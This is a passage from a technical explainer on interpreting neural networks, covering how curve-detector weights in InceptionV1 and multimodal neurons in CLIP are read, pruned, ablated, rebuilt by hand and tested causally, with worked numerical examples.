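Reading a weight requires knowing what the earlier neuron detects. This is easy in the first layer, where the inputs are pixel colours, and researchers often looked only at first-layer weights. Olah (2020), in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, described reverse engineering a network as correctly understanding all the neurons, then understanding the weights between them. At that time the OpenAI group thought it understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, with about 80% coverage in the early layers.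 The curve neurons are early enough for this coverage to help in reading their weights.

### From small curves to larger ones

The curve neurons in mixed3b take input mainly from line detectors and simpler curve detectors in the previous layer, mixed3a. Each mixed3a neuron connects to each mixed3b neuron through a five-by-five grid of weights, one for each position in the window.

Olah and colleagues plotted the grid of weights between an early curve detector and a mixed3b curve neuron with the same preferred orientation. The strong positive weights formed an arc in the shape of the curve that the later neuron detects, and the weights around them were zero or slightly negative. The early detector therefore excites the later neuron most by firing at many points along that arc. Early detectors for the opposite orientation had negative weights all along the arc. Those for a slightly different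 orientation often had stronger positive weights on the side of the arc that they matched better.

A small invented example shows how such weights separate a curve from a line. Suppose the later neuron detects an arch, and two early neurons feed it. One detects small arches and the other detects small upside-down arches. Their weights are

$$W_{\text{arch}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 & -1 & -1 & 0\\ -1 & 3 & 4 & 3 & -1\\ 3 & -1 & -1 & -1 & 3\\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{\text{upside-down}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & -2 & -2 & -2 & 0\\ -2 & 0 & 0 & 0 & -2\\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

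Each early neuron outputs 2 at every point of a curve it prefers, 1 at every point of a straight horizontal line, and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying outputs by weights and adding them up gives these totals, leaving out the constant:

| Image in the window | From the arch detector | From the upside-down detector | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| An arch along the five large positive weights | 2 × 16 = 32 | 0 | 32 |
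| A horizontal line along the second row | 1 × 8 = 8 | 1 × (−6) = −6 | 2 |
| An upside-down arch with its three lowest points in the second row and its ends in the top corners | 0 | 2 × (−6) = −12 | −12 |

The arch and the line each cover five positions, yet the arch scores 32 and the line 2. Part of the difference comes from the early neurons, which respond less to lines, and part comes from the layout of the weights. If the early arch detector responded to the line as strongly as to the arch, it would still contribute only 16, because a straight line leaves the arc at both ends. Five small arches scattered over the bottom two rows would contribute nothing.

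The negative weights may also explain why the mixed3b neurons lack the weak responses to opposite-facing curves that *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) reports in mixed3a. If the early arch detector in the example outputs 0.5 along the upside-down arch, it adds 5 to the total, but the other detector still subtracts 12, so the later neuron does not activate.

### Weights that rotate

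If the ten curve neurons detect the same feature at different angles, their incoming weights should be rotated copies of one another. A neuron that prefers an arch turned by 90 degrees should draw on early detectors turned by 90 degrees, through a grid that is itself turned by 90 degrees. For a rotation $R$, this means

$$w_{Rk,\,Rc}(Rd) \approx w_{k,c}(d),$$

where $w_{k,c}(d)$ is the weight from early neuron $c$ to later neuron $k$ at offset $d$, and $Rk$ and $Rc$ are the neurons that detect the rotated features.

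*Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) showed this pattern in four curve neurons with orientations 90 degrees apart. Early curves with the same orientation excited each neuron, early curves with the opposite orientation inhibited it, and the arc of weights rotated with the neuron's preferred curve. Training did not force the weights to match this way, so the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. It also supports the family claim without relying on any particular set of photographs or drawings.

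But the researchers picked those four neurons because their weights were clean and their spacing was even, so the example shows the pattern at its best. The pattern is also harder to check for the other neurons, because a square grid fits exactly onto itself only after a quarter turn and a comparison at any other angle is approximate.

The researchers also trained a network, roughly modelled on InceptionV1, in which half the neurons had to come in sets of 16 rotated copies. They predicted that it would learn curve detectors if these are a natural family of rotated features. It did, and it also learned detectors for object boundaries and the direction of fur. This is reasonable evidence that curves are useful to an image classifier. It is weaker evidence that curve detectors are a natural family, because the design guaranteed that any feature with an orientation would appear in 16 versions.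 The network also classified images very badly, which the researchers attributed to not having tuned it.

### What the incoming weights can rule out

Weights have an advantage over photographs for checking the purity claim, because the weights into a neuron form a finite list, while nobody can look at every possible image. If every nonzero weight into the curve neuron came from a neuron that detected only curves and lines, fur or brickwork could not excite it.

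Olah and colleagues could tell from the large weights how the neuron detects curves, and they saw no sign that anything else made it fire. But they acknowledged "many smaller weights we don't understand the role of".

Small weights can add up. Say a neuron has 5,000 incoming weights, of which 100 form the curve pattern and 4,900 have a size of 0.02 with random signs. If all the earlier neurons output 1, the small contributions mostly cancel, and their total is typically around $0.02 \times \sqrt{4900} = 1.4$. An image that activated only the neurons with positive weights would add about 49, more than the 32 from the arch above. Feature visualization searches for such images and kept returning curves, so this extreme case is unlikely. But fur might activate 300 related neurons at a level of 3, and if their small weights all happened to be positive, they would add 18. The neuron would then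 fire moderately for fur, and the visualizations can't exclude a weak second function like this.

Some of the small weights probably handle colour and texture. *Curve Circuits* mentions research by Cammarata into how shape neurons receive texture inputs that grow more sophisticated from layer to layer. Other small weights may belong to features that no single neuron represents, like the extra curve features that *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* describes in mixed3b. If mixed3a also spreads some features over many neurons, the weights from such a feature could each look small and meaningless but have a clear combined effect.

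The weights in these plots also rely on the shortcut of multiplying through the small intermediate layer between mixed3a and the curve neurons:

$$w_{k,c}(d) = \sum_m v_{k,m}(d)\, u_{m,c}.$$

Here $u_{m,c}$ connects the early neuron $c$ to the intermediate neuron $m$, and $v_{k,m}(d)$ connects $m$ to the curve neuron $k$. Multiplying these weights ignores the ReLU at $m$. Suppose an intermediate neuron receives 4 from an arc detector and −6 from a texture detector when both output 1, and its own weight to the curve neuron is 2. The multiplied weights are 8 and −12, so they predict a contribution of −4. But the intermediate neuron's inputs sum to −2, which ReLU turns into 0, so the actual contribution is 0. Texture can cancel the arc's contribution through this neuron but can't make it negative, so the multiplied weights overstate the inhibition.

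Limited inhibition of this kind may also help explain combing, in which short lines perpendicular to the curve excite curve neurons. A curve detector has to distinguish a line on a contrasting background from a repeating texture, and it seems to do so partly through weak inhibition from parallel lines beside the curve. *Curve Detectors* suggests that excitation from perpendicular lines may be an easy way to produce such inhibition, because removing the excitation can't lower the neuron's input by more than the excitation had added. Examining the weights allows a test of this explanation that feature visualization doesn't.

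### Where the curve neurons' output goes

A neuron's outgoing weights show which later neurons use it. According to Olah and colleagues, the neurons that take input from the curve neurons detect things that naturally involve curves, such as circles, spirals and three-dimensional curved surfaces, and they use that input in the expected way.

The simplest case is a circle, which has an arch at the top, an upside-down arch at the bottom and sideways curves at the left and right. A circle detector can therefore be built by giving each curve neuron a positive weight at the matching place in the window. Because every orientation contributes somewhere, the detector responds in much the same way however the image is turned. Olah and colleagues found this arrangement at two sizes in their study of rotated weights. Small curve detectors feed a small circle detector in mixed3a, and large curve detectors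 in mixed3b feed a large circle detector in mixed4a.

This argument gives some protection against an incomplete label. If the largest outgoing weights had led to fur detectors, "curve detector" would have missed much of what the neuron contributes to the network. That was a plausible outcome, given the suggestion that combing helps detect fur. A list of later neurons that fit the label doesn't rule it out, and a ranking of all later neurons by weight would be better evidence. Even then, a large weight shows only that a later neuron can use the curve neuron's output. Finding out how much the network's answer depends on the curve neuron requires removing it and measuring the effect.

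### Rebuilding the neurons by hand

The third argument is the most demanding. If researchers understand how the network detects curves, they should be able to build curve detectors themselves, without training and without copying the original weights. Chris Olah built the first version of such detectors for *Curve Circuits*, and Cammarata expanded it.

The hand-made network builds curves in the same stages as InceptionV1. Edge detectors combine into rudimentary lines, then into proper lines and small curves, and then into larger curves. At each stage, positive weights run along the shape that the next neuron should detect. Olah described the result as a reimplementation of hundreds of neurons over five layers. It has around 50,000 weights, but a small Python program could fill them in, presumably because so many are rotated copies of a few patterns.

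On drawn curves, the artificial neurons approximate the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations. They lack the natural neurons' tolerance for changes in colour and texture.

The hand-made network is strong evidence that the method the researchers described can detect curves. They had to give every weight a value, so a serious gap that might go unnoticed in a verbal account would probably have produced neurons that didn't work. The network is more indirect evidence that InceptionV1 uses this method, because different sets of weights can give similar responses. Supporting that claim also requires the plots of the original weights.

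The match between hand-made and natural neurons on drawn curves provides little support for the claim that the natural neurons respond only to curves. If a natural curve neuron also fired weakly for fur, a hand-made neuron with no response to fur could still match it perfectly, because none of the drawings contain fur. The drawings are also the kind of image the hand-made neurons were built to handle. A harder test would show both sets of neurons the same photographs and examine the cases where only the natural neuron fires. Some of these would reflect the hand-made neurons' known weakness with colour and texture, and the rest would be a good place to look for a second function. Another test is to replace the original neurons in InceptionV1 with the hand-made ones.

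Detecting a black arc on a white background is much easier than detecting the edge of a brown dog against a brown sofa. The shortfall in colour and texture suggests that the harder case may depend heavily on the small, unexplained weights. If so, the researchers explained the basic method well but less of what makes the neurons useful on photographs.

### CLIP's neurons and ImageNet categories

In the CLIP study, Goh and colleagues read weights mainly in the other direction, from the multimodal neurons to the network's answers. They began with a classifier for the 1,000 ImageNet categories that used only about three CLIP neurons per category, few enough for a person to look at every weight.

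The classifier placed the right category among its top five guesses 56.4% of the time, which is poor by modern standards but far above the 0.5% expected by chance. The weights also made sense. A bird neuron counted towards bald eagle, magpie and albatross, and a neuron for stringed instruments counted towards violin, banjo and electric guitar. These groups of categories roughly resembled ImageNet's official hierarchy, which CLIP had never received, though one unconventional group consisted of categories related to water.

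These results support the labels in the same way that circle detectors support the label "curve". If the "bird" neuron had counted towards banjos, that would have been evidence against the label. But the weights belong to a classifier that the researchers trained afterwards on ImageNet, so they show how CLIP's neurons can be used, which may differ from how CLIP uses them. The restriction to three neurons also means that if five neurons carry nearly the same information about birds, training may keep only one. The unrestricted classifier from the typographic-attack tests was right more often with one guess than this one was with five, so the three neurons leave out a lot of information.

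### From image neurons to words

CLIP's own weights link image neurons to captions. The network scores how well an image and a text match, and Goh and colleagues approximated the score as

$$\text{score} \approx \frac{x_{\text{img}}^{T}\, W\, x_{\text{text}}}{\lVert x_{\text{img}}\rVert\, \lVert x_{\text{text}}\rVert}.$$

Here $x_{\text{img}}$ lists the activations of the image neurons, $x_{\text{text}}$ is the text network's output vector, and $W$ is a table of weights that the researchers derived from CLIP. The formula is called bilinear because, apart from the division by the vectors' lengths, it is linear in $x_{\text{img}}$ when $x_{\text{text}}$ is fixed, and vice versa.

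For a fixed text, $W x_{\text{text}}$ gives one weight for each image neuron. Take two image neurons and a text vector with two entries:

$$W x_{\text{text}} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & -1\\ 0 & 2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\4\end{pmatrix}.$$

For this text, each unit of activation in the second neuron raises the match four times as much as a unit in the first.

Before comparing an image with a text, the real network merges the activations from all positions with an attention layer, which gives some positions more weight than others depending on the image. The approximation ignores this spatial structure. It is exact for the merging step only if every position has the same activations, which is rarely true of a photograph. Goh and colleagues called the approximation "somewhat extreme" but believed that it captured the right structure.

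The researchers first used the formula to find the text that best matched a given neuron, changing the text step by step to raise its score. The text for the "shocked" neuron began with "omg!", and the text for a neuron that responds to jail mentioned inmates and corrections. These texts are a useful check on the labels because they come from the language side of CLIP, without any images. However, the researchers picked the published emotion examples from a set of 28, so the examples don't show how often the method gives a sensible result.

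### Emotion equations

English has far more words for emotions than CLIP has emotion neurons, so the researchers wanted to know how the network recognizes emotions that have no neuron of their own. They took a standard list of emotion words and put each into three sentences, such as "i am feeling jealous". For each sentence, they calculated the neuron weights $W x_{\text{text}}$. They then used these weights to train a sparse classifier that distinguishes the emotions with few neurons, and removed by hand the neurons that responded to pairs of letters.

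The results can be written as equations, such as jealous = success + grumpy, bored = relaxed + grumpy, and intimate = soft smile + heart − sick. Neurons for objects and periods also contribute. A lightning neuron contributes to "powerful", and a neuron for the years 2000 to 2012 contributes to "embarrassed". The mental-illness neuron contributes to "stressed", "anxious" and "mad", which fits the weaker responses to sad and stressed faces found with Cammarata's labelled photographs. Troublingly, an LGBT neuron contributes to "accepted", a neuron for overweight people to "confident" and a neuron for Asian culture to "pressured".

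The equations list only neurons that helped a sparse classifier distinguish one emotion from the others, so a neuron that mattered equally for every emotion, perhaps one for faces, would not appear. "Bored" may therefore depend on much more than relaxed plus grumpy. Goh and colleagues checked the direction of the main weight in each equation by activating the neuron artificially, but this doesn't show that the equations are complete.

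The researchers also summarized all the emotion words with a few factors. Two factors roughly matched the dimensions psychologists use for mood, pleasantness and intensity, and seven factors nearly matched a well-known set of basic emotions. These matches are limited evidence about the image neurons, because the pattern may come largely from the text network. Each word's weights are a linear function of its text vector, and a language model could learn from text alone that "furious" is close to "angry".

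### The missing circuit

Goh and colleagues didn't present a circuit that builds a multimodal neuron. They didn't explain, for example, how earlier neurons turn pixels into the Spider-Man neuron's response to both a masked face and the word "spider".

Tracing a circuit would help most with the claim that CLIP's multimodal neurons respond to the same concept in photographs, drawings and words. The circuit might resemble one in InceptionV1, where Olah and colleagues traced a dog-head detector through four layers. They found separate pathways for heads facing left and right, which inhibited each other and then joined in neurons that responded to both. A Spider-Man neuron could similarly join separate pathways for faces, drawings and words. Or the pathways might merge much earlier, in neurons that already represent something like "spider". Both designs could produce the same feature visualizations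 and the same responses to photographs and printed words.

The circuit would also help explain neurons that seem to mix subjects by accident, such as the one for Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. Goh and colleagues suspected that such subjects overlap in one superficial respect and the neuron generalizes from each, but they couldn't rule out coincidence. Their explanation would gain support if one detector for the letters "Phil" supplied much of the neuron's input. Without the incoming weights, the evidence for a CLIP neuron's purity comes almost entirely from hand-sorted photographs, which exist for three neurons.

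Tracing such a circuit would take a lot of work because the neurons are near the end of the network, and researchers would first have to understand every layer before them. Polysemantic neurons make this harder. Olah and colleagues pointed out that a weight between two neurons with five meanings each represents 25 possible connections, which can't be considered individually. They had expected circuit-based arguments to remain easy to apply to abstract neurons, but the CLIP study didn't test this.

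### Finding circuits automatically

Another weakness of drawing circuits by hand is that the researcher decides which connections to show. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, raised this about a car detector that the OpenAI group had explained with three connections, from detectors for windows, wheels and car bodies. They asked what justified leaving out the other connections and how much of the neuron's behaviour would remain without them.

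Their method answers both questions by pruning, which means setting weights to zero. They scored each grid of weights between two neurons by its estimated effect on the target neuron's activation $f$:

$$S = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w}\left| a_{h,w}\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_{h,w}} \right|.$$

Here $a_{h,w}$ is the grid's contribution at one position of an $H$ by $W$ map, and the derivative measures how much the target changes when that contribution increases slightly. The score resembles the attribution used for 3b:379 but can span many layers. The researchers kept the grids with the highest scores, removed the rest without retraining, and compared the neuron's activations on 2,000 ImageNet photographs before and after the removal.

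The method worked on several networks, including InceptionV1 and AlexNet, and it preserved activations better than keeping the largest weights did. This suggests that reading circuits by eye could mislead people, since they tend to notice the largest weights. A large weight from a neuron that rarely fires may matter less than a modest weight from one that fires often.

Some neurons could be pruned far more than others without changing their activations much. For one neuron in AlexNet's third convolutional layer, Hamblin and colleagues kept only 13 of 12,864 grids, and its activations still correlated closely with those of the unpruned neuron. The small circuit mostly detects a magenta dot to the right of centre, while the neuron's ordinary feature visualization suggests something far more complex. Examining the weights corrected the impression given by the image alone, although the 12,851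 discarded grids may account for some of the complexity.

Pruning can't show that a neuron has only one function, because it deletes the small weights whose role is in doubt. A correlation of 0.99 leaves about 2% of the variation unexplained, and a second function that appears in one photograph in a thousand could be part of that 2%.

Pruning is better at testing whether a known mixture is real. One AlexNet neuron responds to terriers' faces and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines. These images might share some detail that people overlook. Hamblin and colleagues pruned the network once to preserve the response to terriers and once to preserve the response to cylinders. After heavy pruning, each circuit kept its own response and largely lost the other. The two circuits shared their first-layer connections and diverged after that. As a control, the researchers randomly split a mixture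 of both kinds of image in half, and the resulting circuits overlapped heavily. The neuron therefore seems to have two separate routes to firing. This is firmer evidence of polysemanticity than a judgement that two visualizations look unrelated.

The same experiment on a circle detector in AlexNet supports the account of how networks build circles. Pruning for a single 90-degree arc left a circuit that responded to arcs of many sizes at that orientation but not at others. A circuit for an arc at another orientation shared less than a tenth of its connections with the first. Right-angled corners inhibited the neuron throughout, so it doesn't treat a square as a rough circle.

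Someone could try this on a CLIP neuron by pruning RN50x4 once for photographs of Spider-Man and once for the printed word "spider". Comparing the two circuits would show at which layer the processing of the photographs and the processing of the printed word join.

Circuits for whole categories are much larger. In *Isolating sparse, category-computing circuits in deep neural networks*, Andrade and Konkle (2025) extended the method to all 1,000 category outputs of AlexNet. They pruned each circuit until its accuracy fell below a set threshold, adjusting one constant to correct for overall shifts in activation. On a measure that subtracts false alarms from correct answers, the circuits averaged 47.5% on new images, compared with 52.3% for the full network. The circuits had an average sparsity of 45.3%, so roughly half the connections remained, and most pairs of categories used very similar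 connections.

A person can study a circuit of 13 grids in an afternoon, but half of AlexNet is far too much to read. Recent research on CLIP's transformer versions works with larger parts instead. For example, Hufe and colleagues in 2025 and Liu and colleagues in 2026 searched for attention heads that read text. They identified which heads carry written words but didn't explain the individual weights inside them. Automatic methods have made it much easier to find the connections that matter, but someone still has to work out what those connections compute.

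## Ablating, replacing and activating neurons

The weights show how a neuron could affect the rest of a network. To test whether it does, researchers can change something inside the network, run it again and compare the results. Such a change is called an intervention, and removing a neuron or connection is called an ablation.

Removing a neuron's inputs helps show what makes it fire, while removing the neuron itself or raising its activation helps show what it does for the network. Suppose neuron 3b:379 stops firing when an experimenter removes the small-curve detectors beneath it. That supports the claim that it detects curves, but InceptionV1 might still recognize clocks well without it. If removing 3b:379 makes InceptionV1 worse at recognizing clocks, the network uses the neuron, though perhaps for something other than detecting curves.

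### Removing a neuron's inputs

Let $F$ be a family of neurons in mixed3a, such as the line detectors. Setting them to zero changes the pre-activation of curve neuron $k$ to

$$z_k^{(-F)}(p) = z_k(p) - \sum_{c \in F} \sum_d w_{k,c}(d)\, a_c(p+d).$$

The subtracted part is the family's total attribution. The formula ignores the small intermediate layer between mixed3a and the curve neurons. Removing the family and running the network would include that layer and its ReLU, so it would reveal any errors caused by leaving them out. If the formula were exact, the removal would add nothing to what attribution had already shown. Removing neurons from earlier layers would be more informative still, because no single sum predicts the result after several ReLU steps.

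The most useful ablation for testing the purity claim would keep the line and curve detectors that feed into 3b:379 and remove all its other inputs. If the neuron then responded to photographs much as before, its many small, unexplained weights would matter little. If it still responded to curves but stopped responding to fur, those weights would probably serve a second function.

Local response normalization complicates ablation in the early layers of InceptionV1. It scales each neuron down when neurons in neighbouring channels are active, so zeroing an edge detector before this step also slightly raises the activations of its neighbours. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* reports that the copy of the network in the software library Lucent implemented this step slightly differently, which significantly changed the model's behaviour. Anyone repeating an experiment on the curve neurons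 should first check that they have the same network.

Researchers have removed inputs on a larger scale by pruning AlexNet. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* describes pruning a separate circuit for each of the 1,000 category units. Each circuit was judged by "circuit substitution accuracy", which presumably measures how well the pruned circuit replaces the original. A median of 5.0% of the connections was enough to reach 85% of the unpruned score. Andrade and Konkle used a different measure and kept roughly half of AlexNet's connections.

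The size of a circuit therefore depends heavily on what experimenters measure and how much loss they accept. An 85% standard is reasonable for finding the main route to a category, but it would be a poor test of the purity claim because the missing 15% could include the rare responses in question.

### Choosing what to put in a neuron's place

The simplest way to remove a neuron is to set its activation to zero. This is fairly natural for 3b:379, which fires in only about 11% of cases, so later layers usually receive a zero from it anyway. But if a neuron always output between 40 and 60, setting it to zero would give later neurons a value they had never received in training. The network might then make mistakes because of the unfamiliar value rather than because it had lost useful information.

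A common alternative is to substitute the neuron's average activation. An average of 50 is a normal value for the neuron that stays between 40 and 60. But a curve neuron that fires 11% of the time, with an average activation of 200 when it does, has an overall average of 22. Putting 22 at every position would signal a faint curve everywhere in the image, a pattern no ordinary photograph would produce. So the average can be a worse substitute than zero for neurons that rarely fire.

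An experimenter can also replace the neuron's activations with those it produced on another photograph. Each replacement value is realistic, but it may not fit the rest of the network's activity. For example, the edge detectors may still respond to the rim of a plate while the curve neurons have activations from a photograph of a brick wall. Repeating the swap with many photographs averages out the effects specific to any one photograph, but it doesn't remove the mismatch.

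Raising a neuron's activation has a similar problem, because it shows how the network responds when that neuron fires without the others that normally fire with it. A large enough increase can also push later neurons well outside their usual range. A result is more convincing if a modest increase produces it and similar increases in other neurons don't.

### When removing a neuron changes nothing

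A network may cope with the loss of a neuron because other neurons do the same job. Suppose neuron $A$ outputs 5 for an image and inhibits neuron $B$, which outputs

$$B = \max(0,\, 6 - A).$$

A later neuron adds the outputs of $A$ and $B$, which are normally 5 and 1, for a total of 6. If an experimenter sets $A$ to zero, $B$ rises to 6 and the total stays the same. $A$ would then appear to do nothing, even though it normally supplies five sixths of the total.

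Neurons can also back each other up without any inhibition. If two neurons both detect wheels and either is enough to identify a car, the network can still identify the car after one is removed. Removing both would show that the network needs at least one of them. If ablating a single neuron has no effect, that is therefore weak evidence that the neuron is unimportant.

DeepMind (2018) deleted neurons from image classifiers and measured how much worse the classifiers performed. Neurons with clear preferences, such as those that fired for cats and little else, were no more important than neurons whose preferences were hard to interpret. Other researchers have removed the neurons most selective for a category, and the network did not consistently get worse at recognizing that category. In one case, removing a neuron that closely tracked sentiment made a negligible difference.

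These findings count against treating a clear feature visualization, or even a well-supported claim about what a neuron detects, as evidence that the network depends on that neuron. The neurons' labels could still be correct, because a neuron can detect cats very reliably in a network that has several other ways to recognize them.

The results of removing one neuron at a time can also be hard to interpret. In *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk for the research organization FAR.AI, Olah (2023) described superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading many of them across overlapping groups of neurons. If this is right, removing one neuron slightly damages several features and may eliminate none, so a drop in accuracy would be hard to attribute to the feature in the neuron's label. Olah thought that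 unknown behaviours could always appear until researchers understand this structure.

Removing all ten curve neurons wouldn't remove curve detection from mixed3b. The double curve neurons would remain, along with whatever curve features are spread over neurons that look muddled on their own. A small drop in accuracy might therefore mean either that InceptionV1 makes little use of curves or that it has plenty of other curve detectors.

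### What the curve studies report

*Curve Detectors* lists "using circuit editing to ablate neurons behavior" among the techniques that came out of the project, but it reports no accuracy figures for InceptionV1 with the curve neurons removed.

It also suggests a practical use for circuit editing. The researchers had built a prototype that traces the curves in a photograph using attribution to the curve neurons. The tracings contained unwanted lines at right angles to the curves because of the neurons' preference for "combing". The researchers thought that editing the curve circuits could remove these lines, but they presented this only as a possibility.

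Setting the weights from detectors of perpendicular lines to zero could help explain why combing exists. If combing helps the network detect fur, later fur detectors should respond less after the edit. If it mainly helps curve neurons reject repeating textures, those neurons should start firing for more textures that contain no clear curve. The perpendicular lines would probably disappear from the feature visualizations in both cases, so the visualizations alone couldn't show which explanation is right.

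The network of hand-made curve neurons in *Curve Circuits* could be used for a more ambitious test, replacing InceptionV1's own curve neurons. The hand-made neurons respond to drawn curves much as the natural ones do, but that doesn't show whether the rest of InceptionV1 could use them.

Some accounts make the stronger claim that the researchers inserted the hand-made neurons into InceptionV1 and mostly recovered its original performance. These accounts don't give an accuracy figure or describe the test, so the claim deserves little weight. In his 2023 talk, Olah claimed only that researchers can test curve detectors "up to the point of" rewriting the entire circuit from scratch.

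### How to judge a replacement

Olah compares a network's weights to a compiled program that never had readable source code. On this analogy, building curve neurons by hand is like writing source code for one part of the program. Testing the neurons on drawn curves checks that part by itself, and installing them in InceptionV1 checks whether the whole program still works.

That check needs three measurements: the original accuracy $A_0$, the accuracy $A_-$ with the curve neurons removed, and the accuracy $A_r$ with the hand-made neurons in their place. The share of the loss that the replacement recovers is

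$$R = \frac{A_r - A_-}{A_0 - A_-}.$$

Suppose the network scores 70% originally, 66% without the curve neurons and 69% with the replacements. Then $R$, the fraction of the loss recovered, is 0.75, and the hand-made neurons make up for most of the effect of removing the natural ones. If removal instead lowers the score only to 69.9%, a replacement that brings it to 69.95% recovers half the loss, but the whole effect is 0.1 points and could easily be noise. In this second case, "mostly recovered the original performance" would be true even if the replacements were useless, because the score was already close to the original without them.

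A careful test would therefore focus on photographs that the original network classifies correctly but the ablated network misclassifies. It would also include a control, such as replacements tuned to the wrong orientations. If these worked as well as the correct ones, the network would need only some activity in those channels, regardless of orientation.

The hand-made neurons' weakness with colour and texture would probably lower $R$. The drop would show how much of the natural neurons' contribution lies outside the method the researchers understood. Even an $R$ of 1 wouldn't prove that the natural neurons respond only to curves, though, because later layers might not use a natural neuron's weak response to fur.

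### Swapping activations that should be equivalent

Replacing a whole neuron tests a complete account of how it works. Researchers can also test a narrower claim by changing only what should not matter if the claim is true. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* develops this into a general method. The experimenter states a hypothesis about which information each part of a network uses, then replaces activations in every way that should not affect performance if the hypothesis is true. If performance falls, the hypothesis is wrong or incomplete.

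One hypothesis about 3b:379 is that later layers use its output only as a sign of a curve at a certain orientation. To test this, an experimenter could replace its activation at the rim of a clock with its activation at the rim of a plate, matching the orientation and radius. If the hypothesis is right, the network should still recognize the clock. If the network often fails after swaps like this, the neuron's output probably carries something besides the curve, such as the texture of the edge.

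This test needs a comparison with random swaps. If the network also recognizes the clock when the substitute comes from a patch of grass, it isn't using 3b:379 much for that image, and the successful plate swap provides almost no evidence.

Redwood Research demonstrated the method on two small transformers. One checks whether parentheses balance. The other is a language model with induction heads, components that look for an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what followed it. These cases are convenient because an experimenter can specify text exactly. Photographs are harder, since two curves with the same radius and orientation may differ in contrast, thickness and background, and the experimenter has to state in the hypothesis which of these differences matter. The hand-sorted groups for 3b:379 are too coarse for this because a single "curve" group contains many different curves.

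### Activating CLIP neurons on a blank image

In their CLIP study, Goh and colleagues intervened directly on neurons to check their emotion equations, such as jealous = success + grumpy. They had derived these equations from a simplified formula for the match between an image and a text. For each equation they showed, they ran CLIP on a blank image and artificially increased the last-layer activation of the image neuron with the largest weight. The score for the corresponding emotion word rose.

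The check is useful because it runs CLIP's actual final steps and so could have shown that the formula's weights had the wrong sign. The result makes a wrong sign unlikely for the leading neuron in each of those equations.

But this check tests the approximation on a blank image, where it is most likely to hold. The approximation ignores differences between positions, which are common in a photograph of a jealous person at a party but almost absent from a blank image, except perhaps near its borders.

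A blank image is also favourable because the score depends on the direction of the image's vector and not its length. With the text fixed, the simplified score is

$$s(x) = \frac{w^T x}{\lVert x \rVert},$$

where $x$ lists the image neurons' activations and $w$ gives their weights for that text. Take two neurons with weights of 2 and 1. If a blank image produces activations of $(0, 1)$, the score is 1, and raising the first neuron to 1 increases it to $3/\sqrt{2} \approx 2.12$. Now take a photograph with activations of $(4, 1)$, which scores $9/\sqrt{17} \approx 2.18$. Doubling the first neuron to 8 lowers the score to $17/\sqrt{65} \approx 2.11$. The same neuron, with the same positive weight, raises the score for the blank image and slightly lowers it for the photograph.

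The check also leaves much of each equation untested. The researchers raised only the top neuron, so the check for "jealous" didn't test both "success" and "grumpy". Goh and colleagues report that the matching word's score rose, but they don't compare it with the scores of other words. Activating a "grumpy" neuron might raise the scores for "jealous", "bored" and "angry" together, which would be little evidence of how CLIP tells them apart.

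The equations are supposed to describe how CLIP recognizes emotions, but activating a neuron only shows what it can do. A test of the equation for "jealous" would start with photographs that CLIP already matches to that word. The experimenter would lower the activation of each neuron in the equation to its usual level for other photographs of people, then check whether the match to "jealous" weakened more than the matches to other emotion words. If it didn't, CLIP would have to be recognizing jealousy mainly by other means.

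### Causal tests on photographs

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt later studied vision-transformer versions of CLIP in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (2024). A neuron in these models can affect the output directly or through later components. They found that neither the direct effect nor the overall effect captured what the neurons were doing. They had more success with the second-order effect, which runs from a neuron through later attention heads and then directly to the output.

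Each neuron's effect was significant in fewer than 2% of images. A single direction in CLIP's shared image-text space approximated the effect well, so a small set of texts could describe it. The texts in a set often named unrelated things, such as ships and cars.

They then used these mixtures to make predictions. If one neuron pushes the output toward two unrelated concepts, adding the first to an image might make CLIP more likely to choose the second. They generated images this way, and CLIP misclassified them. This is better evidence about individual neurons than the dollar signs that made CLIP classify dogs as piggy banks, because the predictions came from each neuron's measured effect on the output and would have been hard to guess otherwise.

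On the original CLIP claims, the results support the idea that individual neurons push the output toward concepts people can name, but they count against expecting one subject per neuron, at least in these transformers. Goh and colleagues surveyed neurons in the final convolutional layer of a different kind of network, RN50x4, so the 76% that looked interpretable could still be about right for that model. But that figure came from looking at what activates the neurons, and a second subject may be easier to notice in their effects.

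Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) tested removal more directly in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*. They connected a language model trained only on text to an image network through a single trained linear layer, without changing the language model, and the combined system could write captions. Inside the language model, they found neurons that turned image information into related words. Suppressing these neurons could remove the corresponding concept from the caption.

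This result shows that the system relied on those neurons while describing real images, which is evidence the emotion equations lack. It also makes it more plausible that single neurons can link pictures with words. But it is only indirect support for the Spider-Man neuron, because these neurons help a language model produce text, while CLIP's respond to text already in the picture.

The experiments on attention heads by Hufe and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues fill part of that gap. They strengthen the claim that written words influence CLIP through identifiable parts of the network, but not the claim that one neuron responds to both a word and a photograph of the same subject.

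None of these experiments removes a neuron from the final convolutional layer of RN50x4, where the best-known multimodal neurons are. The results there would be unusually easy to interpret because only the layer that merges the positions comes afterwards. No later neurons could compensate for the loss, although others in the same layer may carry the same information. An experimenter could set the Donald Trump neuron to zero for photographs of Trump, drawings of him and pictures of his printed name, and measure how far the score for a caption naming him fell. A large fall for all three would show that CLIP uses the neuron across the different forms, while a fall only for the printed name would mean that the neuron matters mainly for reading, even though it responds to all three.

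## Whether the checks hold for a network altered to mislead

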